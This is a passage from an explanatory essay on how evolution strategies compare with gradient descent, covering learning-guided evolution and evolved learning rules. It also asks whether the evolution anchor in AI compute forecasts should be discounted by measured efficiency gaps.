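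They then ran the model many more times, following each run until its outcome was settled. With learning, the fully innate solution took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without learning, they estimated the chance at about one in 10 million by extrapolating from easier starting conditions.

The two comparisons start with different proportions of correct genes, so the millionfold benefit of learning doesn't contradict the finding that populations can manage without it. Santos and colleagues made half the genes correct. Fontanari and Santos kept the original mix, in which only a quarter are correct. Without learning, open genes are as useless as wrong ones, so their non-learners faced a much harder problem. When nearly half the genes were correct and very few were open, learning lowered the chance of an innate solution.

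Learning can also hide genetic differences from selection. An individual that needs a few guesses to set its last two connections is almost as fit as one born with them set, so selection only weakly favors the second. Fontanari and Santos found that the innate solution was most likely to take over when individuals had around 250 guesses, and less likely when they had many more, because learning became too easy.

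No one knows how much any of this sped up the evolution of real brains. Hinton and Nowlan said the effect matters only where evolution would have no fitness gradient to follow without learning, and Santos and colleagues saw no clear evidence of it in nature.

### Evolving the learner

ES compares better with backpropagation when it searches for a way of learning rather than for a finished network. An inner loop trains a network, and an outer loop adjusts something the training depends on, such as the learning rule or the starting weights. To get an exact gradient for the outer loop, backpropagation must run back through every update of the inner loop. This can take a lot of memory, and because the chain rule multiplies derivatives across all those updates, the gradient can explode or shrink to almost zero. Engineers often backpropagate through only a short stretch of training, but that biases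 the gradient by ignoring later effects. ES doesn't have to backpropagate through training at all, because it needs only the final score.

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) used ES to improve on PPO, a policy gradient method. They used a small neural network, whose weights ES adjusted, in place of PPO's formula for limiting how far each update can change the policy. Each candidate was therefore a learning rule, and its fitness was the final return of a fresh agent trained with it from start to finish, the equivalent of a lifetime.

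ES rediscovered something like PPO's own limit when it started from scratch. When it started near PPO, it found a rule that outperformed PPO on simulated robots, including some not used in the search. The network in the from-scratch version had about 68,000 weights, few enough for ES to handle, and backpropagation still trained all the agents. The enormous ratios from image classification do not apply to an outer loop like this one, because they compare ES with an exact gradient that takes little compute.

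Waiting for a whole training run before each outer update is slow. Persistent Evolution Strategies, which Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein introduced in 2021, instead updates after each short segment of the run. Each candidate continues training from one segment to the next, and the method keeps a running sum of all the perturbations that candidate has received. It weights each new loss by that sum to account for the later effects of earlier perturbations. This removes the bias that comes from using short segments.

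### Starting weights that learn quickly

The outer loop can also search for good starting weights, which is closer to what a genome provides. In 1990, *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* described using a genetic algorithm to choose a network's starting weights and gradient descent to train them.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, similarly trained every network briefly by backpropagation in each generation and scored it after training. The next generation started with mutated copies of the best networks' weights from before training, so networks did not inherit what their parents had learned.

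The evolved networks were no better at first. On a pole-balancing task, they kept the pole up for an average of 5.28 time steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 6.88 for untrained networks. On a second task, matching items such as a canary with attributes such as flying, 4,000 generations of evolution did not lower the initial loss either. But the evolved network needed 148 passes through the data to master the task, down from 1,597.

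With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each, evolution used 40 million passes to save 1,449 passes per network. About 27,600 networks would have to start from the evolved weights before the passes saved matched the passes used. A species can reach that number because every later member inherits the result.

It is also unclear how much selection contributed. Editors at the journal *eLife* called the evidence "incomplete", and one reviewer asked for a comparison without selection. Another pointed out that similar methods already existed, including ES-MAML from 2020.

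Mutation alone might explain part of the speedup. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without selection, this noise would build up over 4,000 generations to a standard deviation of 0.63, about 11 times the original spread, and larger starting weights can make this kind of network learn faster. In a control consistent with this explanation, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights their genomic network produced for the digit classifier. Accuracy before training fell to chance, but the classifier still learned much faster than usual. Repeating the evolutionary run with parents chosen at random would test the explanation directly.

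### Does pretraining play the part of evolution?

Pretraining slowly sets a language model's weights. The model can then quickly learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without further changes to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. On one view, pretraining is analogous to evolution, and in-context learning to what an animal learns during its lifetime.

Zador made the first half of this argument in 2019, before people commonly applied it to language models. A child would need to ask a question every second for about a year to get as many labelled examples as one image-question system received in training. Animals manage with less because evolution has built much of what they need into their brains, whereas an artificial network has to get everything from its training data. Zador therefore suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name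 as supervised learning. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the comparison to language models in October 2025. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to get a starting point that animals get from their genes.

Pretraining gives the analogy some support. A model has to use the earlier parts of a long document to predict the later parts, so training rewards the ability to learn from context. Natural selection likewise rewards the ability to learn, because it acts on animals after they have had time to learn.

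In a September 2025 interview, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, rejected the idea that pretraining gives later learning a good starting point. He argued that a model trained to imitate text has no goal, and so has no standard of right and wrong to use in learning from experience. This objection is weaker for models that are later trained on rewards, as in the maths and Countdown experiments, where pretraining clearly made the later search easier.

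Evolution and pretraining differ more seriously in what they pass on. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The 253 million constrained bases in the human genome could hold at most 63 megabytes, about 220 times less. Zador makes a similar objection to comparing evolution with transfer learning, in which a network starts from weights trained on another task. A genome has room only for general rules of wiring and learning, while a pretrained model also stores facts, languages and techniques that people learned during their lives and wrote down. In-context learning is also a poor match for lifetime learning, because it leaves the weights unchanged and its effects disappear with the prompt, whereas a brain keeps changing its synapses.

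Pretraining therefore seems to cover both evolution's part and much of what a person learns from experience and from other people. Because the compute used for pretraining covers both, it is a poor estimate of how much gradient descent would need for evolution's part alone.

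## Discounting evolution's computation by the measured gaps

The evolution anchor estimates the computation needed to develop human-level AI by assuming that engineers would need roughly as much as evolution used. One could correct this estimate by dividing it by the measured gap between evolutionary methods and gradient descent, but the result varies by four orders of magnitude depending on which experiment the gap comes from.

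### What the anchor counts

The best-known version comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. TAI means transformative AI, software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report considers six biologically inspired estimates of the computation needed to train it. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at once and the computation that each one does:

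$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm, and $10^{21}$ is roughly how many nematodes are alive at any time. By Cotra's figures, their nervous systems together do slightly more computation than seven billion human brains, and for most of history there were far fewer humans or none. The time is rounded down from Cotra's 600 million years, which is about $1.9 \times 10^{16}$ seconds.

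Cotra gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that training TAI with the methods of 2020 would take about this much computation. She gives another 80% to hypotheses that it would take less, and the last 10% to the possibility that even $10^{41}$ FLOP would not be enough. The computation figure is the middle of a wide distribution, with a spread of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards lower values. Even dividing the figure by 90,000 would therefore move it by no more than Cotra's own uncertainty.

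### Would engineers do better than evolution?

Cotra thinks engineers could search more efficiently than evolution did, and suggests two ways. They could use smaller populations, because natural populations grow as large as their food and territory allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs. They could also test directly for the behaviour they want, because survival is a noisy test of it.

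As evidence, Cotra points to AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Training it took about $10^{23}$ FLOP, which the nematodes in the calculation would perform in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. The comparison is uneven, because AlphaStar only plays one game and a jellyfish has to stay alive, but the difference in computation is enormous.

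Cotra nevertheless left the estimate at $10^{41}$, partly because it might be too low, since it omits the precursors of neurons and the computation needed to simulate DNA. Another reason was that a large reduction would put the anchor below $10^{38}$ FLOP, the median for another hypothesis, in which engineers use gradient descent to train a brain-sized network on tasks that take months or years. Cotra found that odd because the evolution anchor is meant for the case where our optimization methods work less well than SGD.

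The discount has a serious problem because it relies on SGD's advantage over evolution. The evolution anchor matters most if SGD can't train a transformative model, perhaps because it gets stuck in bad local minima, and engineers can't count on that advantage then. If SGD can train one, Cotra's other hypotheses already estimate the computation needed.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give a longer list of ways in which natural selection wastes effort as a search for intelligence:

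- It selects for many other things, such as immune systems that keep up with parasites.
- A better brain may not pay for itself if it uses too much energy, takes too long to mature, or belongs to an animal that will probably die young.
- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and selection makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.
- Populations get stuck at local optima that an engineer could notice and avoid, for example by setting a series of gradually harder tests.

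They think avoiding this waste could save many orders of magnitude of computation, but say nobody knows whether the number is 5, 10 or 25. The gap between evolution strategies (ES) and gradient descent covers little of that list, because it is measured between two ways of improving a network on the same task, and most of the listed savings come from choosing a better task.

Their estimate is a speed, so it must be converted before it can be compared with Cotra's total. They estimate that a computer would need to run at $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP *per second* to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year, which comes to between $3 \times 10^{38}$ and $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP over that year. The low end appears to be a mistake. They assume $10^{25}$ neurons, and their least demanding model of a neuron takes about 1 FLOP per second. Running those neurons a billion times faster than real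 time would take $10^{34}$ FLOP per second, or $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP over the year, which is close to Cotra's figure.

### The division

The table divides $10^{41}$ FLOP by three gaps from the experiments described earlier, first as people usually quote them and then converted to arithmetic.

| Experiment | Gap as quoted | Unit | Anchor after dividing | Gap in arithmetic | Anchor after dividing |
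| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning, ES against policy gradients | 10 | Game frames or simulator steps | $10^{40}$ | About 3 | $3 \times 10^{40}$ |
| Small language model, ES against backpropagation | 180 | GPU-hours | $6 \times 10^{38}$ | About 22,000 | $5 \times 10^{36}$ |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), ES against SGD | 90,000 | Forward passes | $10^{36}$ | 90,000 | $10^{36}$ |

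The evolution anchor is a number of arithmetic operations, so it makes little sense to divide it by a ratio of game frames or GPU-hours. Only the MNIST gap was originally measured in operations. Converting the others lowers the middle estimate by two orders of magnitude, which brings it close to the MNIST estimate. After conversion, the gap nearly disappears in reinforcement learning but is a factor of tens of thousands on tasks with right answers.

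All three numbers are imperfect measures of the computation needed for equal performance, because the reinforcement learning number depends on the choice of baseline, the language models compared were mismatched, and the MNIST figure was partly predicted.

A ratio of experience would be the right divisor in one case, when simulating the environment takes nearly all the computation. Cotra counts only the computation done by brains, but a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of how much computation that would add. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, a negligible addition, though one copy of the game would be too small for $10^{21}$ worms. Simulating living things and their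 surroundings atom by atom would take $10^{60}$ FLOP. The environment would then account for nearly all the computation, so a method that needed a tenth of the experience would need about a tenth of the computation.

Ahuja and Schmidt also distinguish how much computation evolution used from how much people would need to repeat the process with modern technology, which discussions of the anchor often conflate. A discount applies only to the second. Their own calculation, based on the energy available to life on Earth, gives an upper limit of about $2 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP for the first. They list the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms as a reason to lower the anchor but don't quantify it. The estimates they review differ by up to 20 orders of magnitude, so the choice of what to count matters much more than whether the divisor is 3 or 90,000.

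### Lifetime fitness or a target for every example

Natural selection scores an animal by how many offspring it leaves. An engineer who kept that task could not compute its gradient either, because the effect of the genes on the score depends on weather, predators and mates. Estimating the gradient from trials would be roughly what a policy gradient method does, which favours dividing evolution's computation by the smaller of the measured gaps.

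The divisor might even be close to 1, because animals learn for years before their fitness is determined. Backpropagating through that much learning would run into the same problems as it does in the search for learning rules.

The divisor of 90,000 requires a task that supplies the right answer for each example. Engineers train language models on such a task, predicting text. But evolution never learned from text, which exists only because evolved people wrote it. Dividing evolution's total computation by 90,000 therefore doesn't estimate the computation needed to learn from text.

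The division is also unnecessary for that purpose, because training computation can be calculated directly from the size of the model and the amount of text. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. One still has to estimate how large a model and how much text TAI would need, but neither estimate depends on nematodes.

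A compromise would keep the animals and their world but also train each brain to predict what it will sense next, which provides a target at every moment. Agents with similar objectives learned Atari games from far fewer frames than ES used, though perhaps with no less computation. Real brains may already learn partly by prediction. If so, the $10^{41}$ FLOP includes that learning, and adding it again would save less than the Atari results suggest.

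The small divisor barely changes the estimate, but it is more defensible than the large one for the anchor as Cotra defines it, because it comes from experiments where neither method could differentiate the score.

### Is ES a lower limit on nature's waste?

One argument for a large discount is that ES uses evaluations better than natural evolution does, because it learns from every candidate and not only from the survivors. If so, the gap between natural evolution and gradient descent should be at least as large as the gap between ES and gradient descent.

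On a smooth slope with no recombination, this is right, and copying the winners makes only about 1% of the progress that ES does. Applying that factor of 100 to the MNIST gap would raise the divisor from 90,000 to 9 million and lower the anchor to about $10^{34}$ FLOP.

The argument doesn't hold in general. Sexual populations recombine winners' genes rather than just copying them, and in MacKay's model this made adaptation thousands of times faster. Averaging can be a handicap, as it was in the maze. The gap also depends on the effective dimension of the task, which nobody has measured for evolution's search over genomes.

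Natural selection is also wasteful in ways these experiments leave out. Many births and deaths depend on luck. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay on what human evolution implies for AI, adds that very little of what an animal learned could reach later generations until human culture removed that bottleneck. This waste could make nature's true gap far larger than any in the table, but that argument is separate from the ES measurements and doesn't make them a lower limit.

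### Stretching a ratio over 24 orders of magnitude

By the rule of two FLOP per parameter, the MNIST run with SGD took about $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP, and an ES run with enough candidates to match it would take about $2 \times 10^{17}$. The evolution anchor is 24 orders of magnitude larger than the ES run and nearly 29 larger than the SGD run, so any discount based on this experiment assumes that the gap between ES and SGD stays the same over that whole range.

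A trend too weak to notice in the experiments would change the answer completely. Suppose the gap grows as a small power $a$ of the computation $C$ that evolution uses:

$$\text{gap} = 90{,}000 \times \left(\frac{C}{10^{17}}\right)^a$$

| $a$ | Change in the gap for every tenfold increase in computation | Gap at $10^{41}$ FLOP | Anchor after dividing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | Shrinks by 21% | About 360 | $3 \times 10^{38}$ |
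| 0 | None | 90,000 | $10^{36}$ |
| 0.1 | Grows by 26% | About 23 million | $4 \times 10^{33}$ |
| 0.2 | Grows by 58% | About 6 billion | $2 \times 10^{31}$ |

In most of the experiments, a 26% change is well within the variation caused by different runs, baselines and tuning. Even the sign of $a$ is uncertain. Theory suggests that the gap in pretraining grows with model size, but on CIFAR-10 a network with 2.5 times as many parameters needed no more candidates to match SGD. In fine-tuning, 30 candidates per update were enough for models with billions of parameters.

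It is also generous to assume, as the formula does, that recognising digits and evolving a brain lie on the same curve. The two differ in what the search changes, how candidates are scored and whether they learn. A larger MNIST experiment would improve the estimate of $a$ for image classifiers, but it would not show whether the same curve applies to evolving a brain.

### When one method may never arrive

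As in the maze, a ratio at equal performance is meaningless if one method never reaches that performance. SGD could also get stuck when optimizing lifetime fitness, improving quickly at first and then stopping far short of human intelligence.

It is just as possible that the measured gaps are too small. The longest zeroth-order pretraining run never reached backpropagation's loss, so the true gap for that method on that task could be infinite.

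We know of only one case in which evolution produced human-level intelligence, and it may have been lucky. Anyone able to ask how likely this was lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil that correcting for this selection effect could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, which would more than cancel a divisor of 90,000. Erdil also argues that no correction is needed if the important abilities all evolved in the past 10 million years.

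### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach. In one scene of this imagined dialogue, set around 2006, an unnamed forecaster estimates evolution's total computation at $10^{43}$ operations. Yudkowsky argues that anyone could have seen at the time that this was too high. In his view, rerunning evolution appeals to people because it doesn't require knowing how to design a mind. Such knowledge mostly accumulates, so a method needing less computation was bound to turn up, even if few people could have predicted that it would be gradient descent.

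Yudkowsky also objects to comparing the resources at all. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy differently. They also use computation differently, so Yudkowsky considers evolution's total irrelevant.

On this view, dividing by the advantage of gradient descent would not fix the anchor, because it corrects for one improvement that engineers have already found and leaves out all the later ones.

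The objection works well against treating $10^{41}$ as a best guess, but less well against treating it as an upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt call the anchor a "soft upper bound". If evolution produced human intelligence with a certain amount of computation, and engineers could copy the process, they should need no more than that. The bound still holds if they find a method that needs less, as they probably will. They may not be able to copy the process, though, because simulating the environment also takes computation and evolution may have been lucky. Dividing the figure by an uncertain ratio would mean it was no longer an upper bound, so people who use the anchor as a bound have no reason to apply the discount.

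### What later reassessments changed

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, lowered the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% instead of dividing its computation, which avoids having to choose a divisor. The cut was mostly because SGD is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and because engineers can use human knowledge to skip large parts of evolution. The success of SGD makes it less likely that anyone will need as much computation as evolution used, but it doesn't show how much they would need if SGD failed.

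The weight turned out to matter little for the forecast. Cotra's report had put the median date for TAI at around 2052, which Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considers no longer plausible. Alexander blames the error mainly on algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year and later data put at 200%. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so removing everything except the middle hypothesis, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours or days, barely changes the result. (Alexander gives the evolution anchor as $10^{45}$ FLOP, which is Erdil's estimate from the Earth's energy budget and not Cotra's figure.)

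According to Alexander, the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky expected had not happened by February 2026. Yudkowsky was still right that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s, because deep learning itself progressed faster than Cotra's report assumed. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040.

Alexander's growth rates can also convert the discount into time. Earlier forecasts put the growth of effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) at 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, dividing the anchor by 90,000 would bring it within reach about nine years sooner. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, the same division would save about five years, and the divisor of 3 from reinforcement learning would save about six months.
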